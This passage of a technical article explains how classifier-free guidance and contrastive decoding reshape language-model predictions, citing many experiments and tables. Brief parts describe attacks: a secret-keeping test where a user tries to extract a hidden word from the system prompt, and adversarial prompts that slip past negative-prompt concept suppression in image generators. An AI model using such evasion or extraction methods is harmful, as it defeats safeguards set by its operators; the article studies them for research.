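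The subtraction favors information from the prompt for longer when the continuation leaves it out. Sanchez and colleagues tracked which tokens gained most from the subtraction when the prompt was "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and the negative prompt was empty. The continuation described a flight past Notre Dame and the Eiffel Tower but referred to the dragon only as "it". More than 20 tokens into the text, "dragon" and its variants were still among the tokens that gained most, while years such as "1944" lost most.

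The procedure is simple, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have not widely adopted classifier-free guidance for generating text with large language models. The paper instead uses the contrast between the two predictions during training.

### Adding a plausibility mask

The dragon example also contains some strange results. Although the scene is in France, "Rockefeller" was among the tokens that gained most after "flew over", and "Brittany" was among those that lost most. These rankings use only the difference between the predictions. The full formula also includes the positive prediction, but the difference dominates at a high guidance strength.

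Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore added the plausibility mask from contrastive decoding, basing its threshold on the probabilities under the positive prompt. With α = 0.1, the mask brought modest gains. They tested γ up to 2, which means a β of at most 1. O'Brien and Lewis had already found that the mask's exact setting matters little in that range.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the mask departs from the Bayes' rule derivation. A token can be strong evidence for the prompt and still be a bad choice, and in such cases the mask overrides the implicit classifier.

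Negative prompting has a related flaw when the user has no positive prompt and only wants to avoid something. The positive run then uses a neutral prompt, and subtracting logits amounts to dividing the neutral probability by a power of P(c̄ | w), the probability that the text belongs to the unwanted category. If one word has a 1% chance of belonging to that category and another has a 0.1% chance, both are harmless, but at β = 1 the second gets ten times the boost. Koulischer and colleagues argue that the correct factor is 1 − P(c̄ | w), which is 0.99 for the first word and 0.999 for the second, so the push away from the negative prompt should be strong where the unwanted feature is likely and vanish where it is absent. In a one-dimensional test with a known solution, their corrected rule reproduced the right distribution and ordinary negative prompting failed. They caution that the failure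 may be less severe in realistic settings.

For text, the same correction means subtracting probabilities instead of logits. If unwanted text makes up a share π of what the neutral prompt produces, then removing it leaves

neutral probability − π ÷ (1 − π) × (negative probability − neutral probability)

With π = 20%, the factor π ÷ (1 − π) is 0.25. A word with a probability of 10% under the neutral prompt and 50% under the negative one drops to exactly zero, because all of its occurrences come from unwanted text. A word with probabilities of 10% and 0% rises only to 12.5%, whereas subtracting logits would boost it without limit. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses a rule of this form in a diffusion language model, varies its strength during generation, and compares it with subtracting logits at a fixed strength.

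### What to put in the second context

Leaving the negative context empty is the simplest choice, but it can backfire when the prompt contains information as well as instructions. In a guessing game that Mu and colleagues use as a test case, the system prompt gives the secret answer, "submarine", and forbids the model to repeat it, while the user tries to get the model to print it. Removing the whole system prompt also removes the secret, so "submarine" is very unlikely in the negative context. It may be more likely in the positive context despite the rule, and subtraction would then make the leak more likely.

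Mu and colleagues also tried a negative prompt that omits only the rules, keeping the description of the game and the secret answer. Without the rules, nothing discourages the model from printing "submarine", so the penalty falls on that word, as intended. But across their whole rule-following benchmark, the two versions' scores differed by at most about three points at any strength.

*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared four negative prompts. One omitted the instruction, one replaced it with a random word, and one deleted some of its words and shuffled the rest. The fourth, called "opposite", replaced it with "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right." The method subtracted 0.3 times the negative logits from the positive ones, which is equivalent to β = 0.43 for greedy decoding, and used no mask.

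They tested the method on 119 language tasks that were not in the models' training data, with 100 examples of each. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three models are from the Tk-Instruct family, and OpenSNI is a version of LLaMA trained on the same collection of tasks.

| Negative instruction | Tk-Instruct 770M | Tk-Instruct 3B | Tk-Instruct 11B | OpenSNI 7B |
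|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 41.10 | 45.36 | 46.01 | 48.05 |
| Shortened and shuffled | 41.68 | 46.37 | 46.98 | 48.46 |
| Random word | 41.77 | 46.46 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| Left out | 41.79 | 46.35 | 47.29 | 49.04 |
| "Opposite" | 42.21 | 46.69 | 47.43 | 49.47 |

Kim and colleagues emphasize that "opposite" gave the best results on all four models. They also found that the more an instruction hurt a model when used alone, the more it helped when subtracted. But the margins are small, since leaving the instruction out already gives between 60% and 90% of the gain from "opposite". On a second dataset, "opposite" raised the 770M model's score by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for leaving the instruction out.

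One likely reason for the small margins is that the "opposite" text replaces the original instruction in the negative context, so the model has no specific task to do the opposite of. But Kim and colleagues also tried keeping the original instruction next to the "opposite" text, and this did not improve the results.

The largest gain was on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that had not trained on this collection. Its score rose from 23.61 to 31.38 when the negative prompt used the "opposite" instruction, and to 31.21 when it contained no instruction. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and follow instructions far less reliably than current ones, so the subtraction had more to correct.

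The second context can also consist of vectors instead of words. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so a developer can train such vectors directly to produce the unwanted behaviour. Unlike writing a prompt, this requires training.

### When the negative prompt changes too little

If the positive and negative predictions are identical, the formula returns the positive prediction unchanged at any guidance strength. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in their paper on image generation, *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. A user can write a prompt that avoids naming a forbidden subject but leads the generator to nearly the same prediction as the negative prompt. Subtraction then has almost no effect, and the generator produces the forbidden image. Jain and colleagues confirmed that the two predictions were closer for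 such adversarial prompts than for ordinary ones.

Their remedy starts from a third prediction, made with no prompt, and adds a multiple of the difference between the positive and negative predictions. If those two predictions are the same, the output falls back to an unprompted image instead of the forbidden one. In a chat model, the equivalent fallback would ignore the user's request, which may be acceptable for a harmful request but not for an ordinary one.

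Kim and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in text. On keyword tagging, the 11B model's internal representations of the original and altered instructions partly overlapped, and subtraction raised or lowered its score by less than a point. On word analogies, the representations were clearly separate and the score rose by 2 to 4 points. A clear difference does not guarantee a benefit, though, as OpenSNI's score on the same word analogies fell from 43.33 to about 35.

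O'Brien and Lewis ran the most direct test of a negative prompt against a small amateur model, using GSM8K. Their normal prompt contained eight worked solutions to other problems. For the negative prompt, they sampled solutions to those eight problems from LLaMA-7B and kept wrong ones, so that the examples would encourage the kinds of mistakes LLaMA models make.

| Method | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
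|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 10.7% | 17.4% | 35.3% | 51.0% |
| Negative prompt | 11.4% | 17.5% | 36.9% | 52.0% |
| Small amateur | 14.3% | 22.7% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| Both combined | 12.7% | 20.7% | 42.9% | 54.7% |

The negative prompt helped slightly at every size, but its one-point gain on the 65B model is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points. The small amateur raised the score by 5.8 points. Combining the two methods was worse than the small amateur alone at all four sizes.

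O'Brien and Lewis attribute the weak result to how well the model still performs with the negative prompt. Given the wrong examples and no subtraction, the 65B model solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 51.2% with correct examples and 13.5% without any worked steps. Even a wrong solution shows the model that it should reason step by step, which accounts for most of the benefit of the examples. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that a negative prompt that impairs the model more might work better.

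This cannot be the whole explanation. The fully trained 7B model solves only about 11% of the problems, far fewer than the badly prompted 65B model, yet it was a worse amateur. How much subtracting the second run helps therefore depends on whether its predictions differ from the expert's at the tokens where the expert goes wrong, not on how badly it performs overall. A model that reads wrong examples probably makes the same prediction as before at most tokens, so subtracting it has little effect. A prompt without worked steps would change the predictions much more, but the penalty would then fall mainly on answering too early rather than on faulty reasoning.

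Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that correct examples should be kept out of the negative context. They gave three models two examples of the task, either in both contexts or only in the positive one, and all three models scored lower when the examples were in both. With the instruction left out, Tk-Instruct 770M scored 47.94 with examples only in the positive context and 46.95 with examples in both, compared with 47.63 without subtraction. The examples show the model what the task is, so the negative run performs it too well.

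A bad prompt can still be useful if the only available amateur is too strong. Kim and colleagues gave smaller Tk-Instruct models the "opposite" instruction and used them as amateurs. With the smallest amateur, the normal instruction worked slightly better. With larger amateurs, results with the normal instruction got worse, while those with the "opposite" instruction stayed steady.

### What guidance does to the distribution

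Sanchez and colleagues tested how guidance changes a model's predictions by applying it to Falcon-7B, a 2023 model without instruction training, on 32,902 prompts from a public collection. The mean entropy of the predictions fell from 5.4 to 4.7. This cuts the effective number of candidate tokens by 38% if the entropy is in bits, or by half if it uses natural logarithms.

Lowering the temperature would also reduce entropy, but unlike guidance, it never changes the ranking of tokens. Sanchez and colleagues compared the sets of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, with and without guidance, and found that the two sets shared only about half their tokens. The tokens at the top changed less and mostly switched places.

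Guidance can also flatten the distribution instead of concentrating it. Kim and colleagues found that subtracting the "opposite" prediction made Tk-Instruct 3B's answers more evenly balanced on yes-or-no tasks where it had tended to give the same answer every time. This would be expected if the model favours "True" whatever the instruction, because the subtraction would then remove part of that bias. Some of the flattening probably comes from their weights of 1 and −0.3, which sum to 0.7 and so have the same effect as raising the temperature to about 1.4.

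Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to resemble instruction tuning, since both should make the model depend more on its prompt. They compared the guided model with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version. The two had similar entropy, but their likely tokens were largely different. Across texts, the guided model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, correlated at 0.94 with the original model's and only 0.70 with the instruction-tuned model's.

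Sanchez and colleagues then looked for cases in which guidance and instruction tuning do agree. Agreement was slightly higher for longer prompts, with a correlation of 0.05. This is statistically significant because there were almost 33,000 prompts, but it explains only about 0.25% of the variation. Since the two methods change the predictions in different ways, the researchers suggest that guidance might still help a model that is already instruction-tuned.

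## Why subtraction can improve the output

Researchers have explained the gains from subtraction in four ways. The weaker model may have more of the faults that both models share. Good text may be text that a less informed reader could not predict. The difference between the two models' predictions may point towards what a much larger model would predict. That difference may instead measure a reward that training has built into the stronger model. All four explanations lead to the same formula, but they imply different conditions under which it should fail.

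### Shared faults

Li and colleagues argue that when both models favour a repetitive token, the larger one is often less sure of it and leaves some probability for good alternatives. Subtraction then moves the choice towards those alternatives.

To check this, they scored three kinds of encyclopedia text. The figures are averages per token.

| Text | Expert's log-probability | Expert's minus amateur's |
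|---|---|---|
| Repetitive output | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Human writing | −3.20 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | −2.93 | 0.59 |

The repetitive text ranks first by a wide margin under the expert's own probability, and last under the difference. Its score is still positive, so the expert assigns it a higher probability than the amateur does, by a factor of about 1.2 per token. It ranks below human writing only because the factor for human writing is about 1.9.

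The support is much weaker for incoherence, since sampled text scores almost as well as human writing on coherence. This may be partly because incoherence depends less on model size than repetition does. With greedy decoding, 71% of GPT-2 XL's four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 40% for the far larger GPT-3 Davinci. The coherence scores for their sampled text were nearly the same, at 0.56 and 0.57. If two models are equally incoherent, subtracting one's predictions from the other's would do little to reduce the incoherence.

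Contrastive decoding nevertheless raised GPT-2 XL's coherence to 0.69. Much of this rise seems to come from withholding the prompt from the amateur model, because coherence was only 0.60 when the amateur received it. The 0.60 may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical figures for a run without the mask, which contradicts its main results.

O'Brien and Lewis compared about 26,000 sampled solutions to GSM8K math problems with and without subtraction. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 51.1% with subtraction. The solutions had almost the same length and followed the expected format equally often, so longer answers and better formatting don't explain the gain. The solutions did copy less from the question, and a small model could plausibly do more of this copying than a large one.

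They also sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand. Subtraction reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but raised arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. If the amateur already gets easy sums right, the penalty falls on correct digits, which could explain the extra arithmetic errors.

### What a listener could not predict

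Li and colleagues also interpret contrastive decoding through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a form of cooperation. Later researchers in this tradition described a trade-off between saying what is true and relevant and telling the listener something new. Here, the expert corresponds to the knowledgeable speaker and the amateur to the less informed listener. The expert's probability keeps the text relevant, and the subtraction removes what the listener could have guessed, which in the Hawaii example is "Honolulu" but not "1961".

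This agrees with Holtzman and colleagues' conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious. It also fits the reduced copying on GSM8K, since repeating the question adds no information. But shared faults would explain the same results, so the results are not evidence for one account over the other.

The interpretation is less helpful for choosing an amateur. A trigram model captures less about language than any small neural model, so almost nothing would be predictable to it, yet it made a poor amateur. Predictable words are also often correct, particularly in a calculation.

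Li and colleagues give a more exact version of this argument in terms of mutual information. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from the expert or the amateur. If the expert assigns it three times the probability that the amateur does, there is a 75% chance that it came from the expert. The text with the highest contrastive score is therefore the one most likely to have come from the expert. A text can be typical of the expert without being good, so the argument still depends on the assumption that the models differ mainly in quality.

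### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, propose that subtraction estimates what a larger model would predict. They assume that each token's logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The amateur and the expert provide two points on this line. Adding β × (positive logit − negative logit) to the expert's logit extends the line by β times the distance between them, to a hypothetical model of size

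**expert size × (expert size ÷ amateur size)^β**

With a 65B expert and a 1.5B amateur, the hypothetical model has about 430 billion parameters at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. Chang and colleagues write the rule with an amateur temperature T, which equals 1 + 1/β in the notation used here. The hypothetical model's size grows without bound as T approaches 1. Their proof requires T to be above 1, so the theorem does not cover the settings Li and colleagues used in 2022.

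This argument is a reason to choose both models from the same family. If their training data differed, subtraction would also amplify those differences. In Chang and colleagues' example, an amateur that mentions Biden rather than Trump more often than the expert does would push the output towards Trump, regardless of the facts. Li and colleagues paired models from different developers, GPT-J and GPT-2 small, which share a vocabulary. The resulting text scored 0.93 on MAUVE, slightly better than with GPT-2 XL as the expert, but MAUVE does not measure factual accuracy.

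Other results from O'Brien and Lewis are hard to reconcile with the straight-line assumption. When they raised β from 0.5 to 1, the 65B model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.8% to 44.6%, although the hypothetical model became more than six times larger. The fully trained 7B amateur is closer to the expert, so the extrapolation is shorter and should be safer, and at β = 0.5 it still corresponds to a model of about 200 billion parameters, but using this amateur slightly lowered accuracy. Chang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails on some tasks, and suggest that this is why the best T varies by task.

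### Why obvious answers can lose

Chang and colleagues call one such failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models rate that answer as likely, but only the expert also rates "Invertebrates" as plausible, which is a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly.

Suppose that "Bees" has a probability of 40% under the amateur and 60% under the expert, while "Invertebrates" has 0.5% and 10% (illustrative figures). At β = 1, the formula multiplies the expert's probability for "Bees" by 1.5, giving 0.9, and that for "Invertebrates" by 20, giving 2.0. The worse answer scores higher, even though the expert gives the better one a higher probability. A mask with α = 0.1 does not prevent this, since its threshold is only 6%. A milder penalty of β = 0.5 does, giving weights of 0.73 for "Bees" and 0.45 for "Invertebrates".

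The problem comes from extending the logits, because a twentyfold rise is then followed by another twentyfold rise. Extending the probabilities by the same step instead would give 80% for "Bees" and 19.5% for "Invertebrates".

Chang and colleagues' correction, Asymptotic Probability Decoding (APD), therefore works with probabilities. For each likely token, it fits an exponential curve to the probabilities from models of different sizes, including intermediate ones that provide more points for the fit. The curve levels off as models grow, and APD treats that level as the prediction of an infinitely large model.

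Fitting curves during generation would be slow, so the method fine-tunes the amateur in advance on a million lines of Wikipedia. At each training step, subtracting the amateur's prediction gives a proposed limit for each token, and a small network tries to fit a curve that reaches this limit and matches the probabilities from the real models. If no curve fits, the error is used to adjust the amateur. The fine-tuned amateur then replaces the original, and generation takes no more computation than ordinary contrastive decoding.

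The APD experiments used Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023, and a 70-million-parameter amateur. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answers, where lower is better.

| Test | 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | APD | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.188 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.140 |
| QASC, question only | 8.127 | 7.741 | 7.766 | 7.612 |
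| QASC, question with relevant facts | 5.702 | 5.693 | 5.020 | 4.783 |

The two QASC rows are the best evidence for obvious blindness. Contrastive decoding helps when the prompt contains only the science question. When the prompt also includes the relevant facts, which make the answer more obvious, contrastive decoding gives almost no benefit, but APD still improves on the expert.

It is less clear from the results whether extrapolation itself causes the gain. When Chang and colleagues fitted the curves during generation, without fine-tuning the amateur, perplexities were 2.281 on LAMBADA and 8.245 on CommonsenseQA, close to those of the unaided 6.9B model. Much of APD's gain therefore seems to depend on the fine-tuning.

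In open-ended writing, APD reduced the share of named entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. With OPT-6.7B and one nucleus sampling setting, the share fell from 35.96% with contrastive decoding to 32.29% with APD. But the share of continuations with severe repetition rose from 2.49% to 5.15%, so there may be a trade-off between reducing unsupported names and avoiding repetition.

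### The difference as a reward

The reward explanation comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training starts from a reference model, usually one already trained on example answers to follow instructions. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use the theory behind DPO to justify subtracting this reference model during generation.

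The theory assumes that each response has a reward, and that the larger the difference between two rewards, the more likely people are to prefer the better response. The ideal model earns a high average reward without moving too far from the reference. If κ is the weight on staying close, the ideal model is

trained probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ κ) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. (Papers on DPO write β for κ, but here β is the guidance strength.) Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

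**reward = κ × log(trained probability ÷ reference probability) + κ × log Z**

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore does not need a separate reward model. It adjusts the trained model until the log-ratio is higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones, and this log-ratio serves as an implicit reward.

Now let the trained model supply the positive prediction and the reference the negative one. For whole responses, the guidance formula becomes

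new probability ∝ reference probability × exp((1 + β) × reward ÷ κ)

At β = 1, the reward counts twice as much as it did in training. For example, if the reference model assigns a probability of 10% to a good response and 90% to a worse one, and the good response's reward is κ higher, even an ideally trained model assigns the good response a probability of 23%, because it keeps part of the reference's bias. Subtraction raises this to 45% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 2.

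Subtraction also amplifies what the model learned from rejected responses. If DPO has cut the probability of an evasive phrase from 8% to 4%, subtraction with β = 1 halves it again, to 2% before rescaling.

Alignment-Aware Decoding applies this idea one token at a time. It uses the usual mask, with α = 0.1, on the trained model's predictions and picks the remaining token with the highest ratio of trained to reference probability. This is the original contrastive decoding score with the reference model as the amateur, but with greedy decoding instead of beam search. The mask matters because DPO's relatively small datasets make the ratio unreliable for rare tokens.

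The log-ratio between any two models can be called a reward, but this explains the improvement only if the ratio reflects something desirable. In DPO, it reflects the preferences used in training. With a negative prompt, Bayes' rule makes the ratio evidence for the wanted prompt over the negative one. With an ordinary small amateur model, the ratio only favors whatever distinguishes the larger model from the amateur, whether or not that is desirable.

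Berdoz and colleagues tested this difference by changing the model they subtracted from an 8B Llama model trained with DPO. On one dataset, greedy decoding scored an average of 13.64 on a separate reward model. Subtracting the matching reference model raised the average to 19.27, whereas subtracting a 1B Llama assistant lowered it to 13.08 and subtracting a 3B one lowered it to 10.88. The small assistants had also learned to follow instructions, so subtracting them may have removed some good behaviour.

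Two other results suggest that the implicit reward is only approximate. When Berdoz and colleagues used beam search to find responses with even higher ratios, the scores fell as they added beams, unless they switched off the subtraction wherever the model was already confident. Their method also gave mixed results on models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They say this is because PPO does not preserve the gap between the trained model and its reference. But the equation for the ideal model is the same whichever algorithm finds it, so this suggests that real models can end up far from that ideal.

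### Why token-by-token subtraction gives a different result

The reward derivation, like the Bayes one, describes whole texts, so rescaling the probabilities after every token changes the result here too.

In this example, each text has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is x or y. The negative model gives all four texts the same probability. The positive model also gives A and B equal probability. After A, it gives x and y equal probability, but after B, it gives x a probability of 90%. The last two columns compare the results at β = 1.

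| Text | Positive | Negative | Whole-text formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 25% | 25% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| A y | 25% | 25% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| B x | 45% | 25% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| B y | 5% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The whole-text formula squares each text's positive probability and divides the result by its negative probability. This gives weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 1.32. Texts that start with B account for 0.82 of the 1.32, or 62%.

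When the weighting is applied token by token, B stays at 50% because both models give the same probabilities for the first choice. After A, the weights for x and y are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1. After B, they are 0.9² ÷ 0.5 = 1.62 and 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, which sum to 1.64. Dividing each pair by its sum turns the weights into probabilities that add up to one, but it also removes the advantage B should have gained from leading to a strongly preferred text.

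The token-by-token method generally divides by a different constant after each partial text, while the whole-text formula divides by a single constant at the end. The constant for a partial text is large when the two models' predictions are about to differ strongly. Including this effect would require information about those future differences before the current token is chosen.

In Berdoz and colleagues' derivation, an ideal DPO model's log-ratio for a token includes the change in the expected value of the text, not just an immediate reward. However, these expected values are calculated for the original reward strength, and multiplying the log-ratio by 1 + β rescales them without recalculating them for the stronger reward.

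Beam search comes closer to the whole-text objective because it adds up the scores without rescaling them after each token. This could be one reason Li and colleagues got better text from search than from sampling, though search also avoids unlucky random choices.

### Testing the mask without the contrast

The plausibility mask also changes the output, because removing unlikely tokens brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. A gain over ordinary sampling therefore does not show that any of these explanations is right. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the mask's effect and a simple shift towards the answer "Yes" explain the reported gains in models that process both images and text.

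They examined methods meant to stop these models from describing objects that are not in the image. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) makes the negative prediction from a noisy copy of the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least important parts of the image. The main test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a chair, and the correct answer to half of them is "Yes".

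Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the prediction a model makes from a noisy copy of the image. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the noisy image mostly led to "No", so the subtraction favoured "Yes" whether or not the object was there. On one set of questions, VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% with greedy decoding to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already said "Yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. A crude rule that changed close decisions to "Yes" reached 89.6% accuracy on the first set, higher than VCD.

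For sampling, Yin and colleagues also tested the mask without the subtraction. They conclude that the mask accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain, but their figures are less decisive. Across three models and three sets of questions, the mask alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points, or about half to nine-tenths of that gain. VCD scored higher than the mask alone in all nine comparisons, though the shift towards "Yes" could explain the difference.

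*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to captions, where a bias towards "Yes" cannot help. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image. Both contrastive methods used α = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
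| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The mask alone beats both contrastive methods on the two newer models. SID does better than the mask on LLaVA, but the difference is small for a test with 500 images, and greedy decoding has the lowest error rate on all three models. Bendre and colleagues also kept the mask but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. On LLaVA, the error rate was 51.4% with numbers matched to VCD and 51.5% with numbers matched to SID, so the random numbers did at least as well as the real contrasts.

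To find out why, they then compared LLaVA's wrong "Yes" answers with its correct ones. VCD's subtraction favoured "Yes" less for the wrong answer in only 52% of pairs, hardly better than chance. The figures for ICD and SID were 64% and 69%, but ICD's shifts were too small to change many answers, and SID still pushed most wrong answers further towards "Yes". The degraded runs kept much of the information about which objects were present, so subtraction largely cancelled the signal it was supposed to strengthen.

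These objections do not apply to all text experiments. The expert's top token always passes the mask, so the mask alone cannot change greedy decoding. LLaMA-65B's gain on GSM8K was measured with greedy decoding, so it must come from the subtraction. A bias towards "Yes" cannot explain the gain either, because the answers are numbers. In O'Brien and Lewis's majority-vote test, the mask alone gave no gain, which also suggests that the subtraction is responsible.

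A move towards greedy decoding also cannot explain the results in open-ended writing. Greedy text from GPT-2 XL loops and scores only 0.05 on MAUVE for encyclopedia articles, compared with 0.92 for contrastive decoding. It is harder to tell how much the mask contributes to the smaller lead over nucleus sampling, which scored 0.87. Li and colleagues ran nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, which usually lets through more unlikely tokens than a mask with α = 0.1.

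## How strong the penalty should be

Subtracting a small amateur model's predictions raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K at a penalty strength of β = 0.5 but lowered it at β = 1. A badly chosen strength can therefore reduce accuracy by more than a good one improves it. The best value depends on the task and on which two predictions are contrasted, and most researchers find it by trying several.

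### What changes as β rises

The four-token example used earlier to explain the mask also shows what happens as the penalty grows. The expert gives A 50% and B 30%, while the amateur gives A 70% and B 10%. The columns for A, B and C give the probabilities when the mask removes D, the implausible token. The last column gives D's probability without the mask.

| β | A | B | C | D, without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
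| 0 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 19.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 44.1% | 37.9% | 18.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 46.1% | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 62.6% | 12.6% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 86.4% | 5.5% | 97.0% |

A weak penalty makes close candidates change places. Write r for a token's positive probability divided by its negative one. B then overtakes A as soon as

**β > log(A's positive probability ÷ B's) ÷ log(B's r ÷ A's r)**

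Here that is log(0.50 ÷ 0.30) ÷ log(3.00 ÷ 0.714), or about 0.36. If B were much less likely than A, or if the amateur's probabilities for the two were closer, the swap would need a larger β.

A stronger penalty reduces variety. At β = 2, B has 86% of the probability, so repeated sampling nearly always gives the same token. Beyond that, the ratio outweighs the expert's probabilities. Without a mask, D becomes the most likely token. With a mask, C becomes more likely than A at a β of about 3.4, although the expert gives A more than twice the probability of C. Several such choices in a row make a story incoherent, and a single one can make a calculation wrong.

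### Why the same β can be mild or severe

The formula adds β × (positive logit − negative logit) to each token's logit, so the size of the change depends on the gap between the predictions as much as on β. A gap of 4 at β = 0.5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 2. A small amateur model's predictions often differ sharply from a large expert's, whereas two prompts that differ by one word give similar predictions at most tokens. This probably explains why results in the GPT4All chat study, which changed one word of the system prompt, peaked at β = 2, while LLaMA-65B did worse at β = 1 than with no penalty.

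The mask limits the damage the penalty can do. At α = 0.1, the least likely token that can survive the mask has a tenth of the top token's probability. To overtake the top token, its r must be more than 10^(1/β) times the top token's r. That is a factor of 10,000 at β = 0.25, 100 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 1 and about 3 at β = 2. Factors of 10 are common between models of very different sizes, but factors of 100 are much less common, which may be why β = 1 is so much riskier than β = 0.5.

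The sampling temperature interacts with β too, even though the weights 1 + β and −β add up to one. If the negative prediction is flat, subtracting it leaves (1 + β) times the positive logits, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1 + β. With β = 0.5, a temperature setting of 0.6 becomes an effective temperature of 0.4. Real negative predictions are rarely that flat, but the less informative they are, the more β acts as a temperature control. Under greedy decoding, this temperature effect disappears.

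### Sweeps on reasoning problems

O'Brien and Lewis tried four strengths on GSM8K, with the 1.5B model as the amateur throughout.

| β | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

The three smaller experts do best at β = 0.5. The 65B model scores 0.9 points higher at 0.25 than at 0.5, but that difference is within the standard error. The same paper's main results for β = 0.5 differ from this sweep by up to 0.7 points, which also shows how noisy the scores are. The fall to 44.6% is far too large to be noise.

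The difference in size between expert and amateur is a poor guide to the right β. O'Brien and Lewis observe that a high β does more harm when the gap between the two is large, which fits the 65B model, about 43 times the size of its amateur. But the 30B model keeps most of its gain at β = 1, while the 7B model, the closest in size to the amateur, loses nearly all of it.

They also used the contrastive score to rank answers to multiple-choice questions, where one bad token can't cause errors later in a solution. Here β = 1 did little harm. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene, accuracy rose from 84.2% without a penalty to 87.4% at β = 0.5 and 88.0% at β = 1. On the easier half of a set of school science questions, it fell from 79.1% to 79.0% and then 76.9%. The eight individual scores average 72.4% without a penalty, 73.5% at β = 0.5 and 73.1% at β =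 1. (The paper prints 74.9% and 74.5% for the last two, which don't match its individual scores.) Weighting the expert and amateur equally, as the original 2022 score does, gave worse results than giving the amateur less weight.

Sanchez and colleagues varied the strength of classifier-free guidance on chain-of-thought problems, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They tested two chat models from 2023, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, on GSM8K and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. At low strengths, more responses ended in an answer the scoring software could read, and accuracy rose. At high strengths, the responses were just as well formed, but accuracy fell.

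This is probably because the prompt contains examples of the answer format, so increasing the prompt's influence makes the model follow that format more closely. The correct next step in a solution depends mostly on the earlier steps, which appear in both contexts. A developer who checked only whether the answers were readable would therefore set the strength too high.

Too much guidance can also cause the repetition that contrastive methods are supposed to prevent. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a response from Qwen3-8B, with guidance applied at every token, in which the model kept making a claim about a function, retracting it and making it again. This single example does not show how often guidance causes such loops.

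### Sweeps on system prompts

Mu and colleagues varied γ from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 (β from 0 to 1) on five tests of whether a model obeys its system prompt. The table gives pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with α = 0.1. They tried two negative prompts on the rule-following test, and the table gives the higher of the two pass rates at each strength.

| Test | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Best |
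|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the system prompt | 51.9% | 50.2% | 54.4% | 55.6% | 57.7% (β = 0.7) |
| Distracting examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.8% (β = 0.6) |
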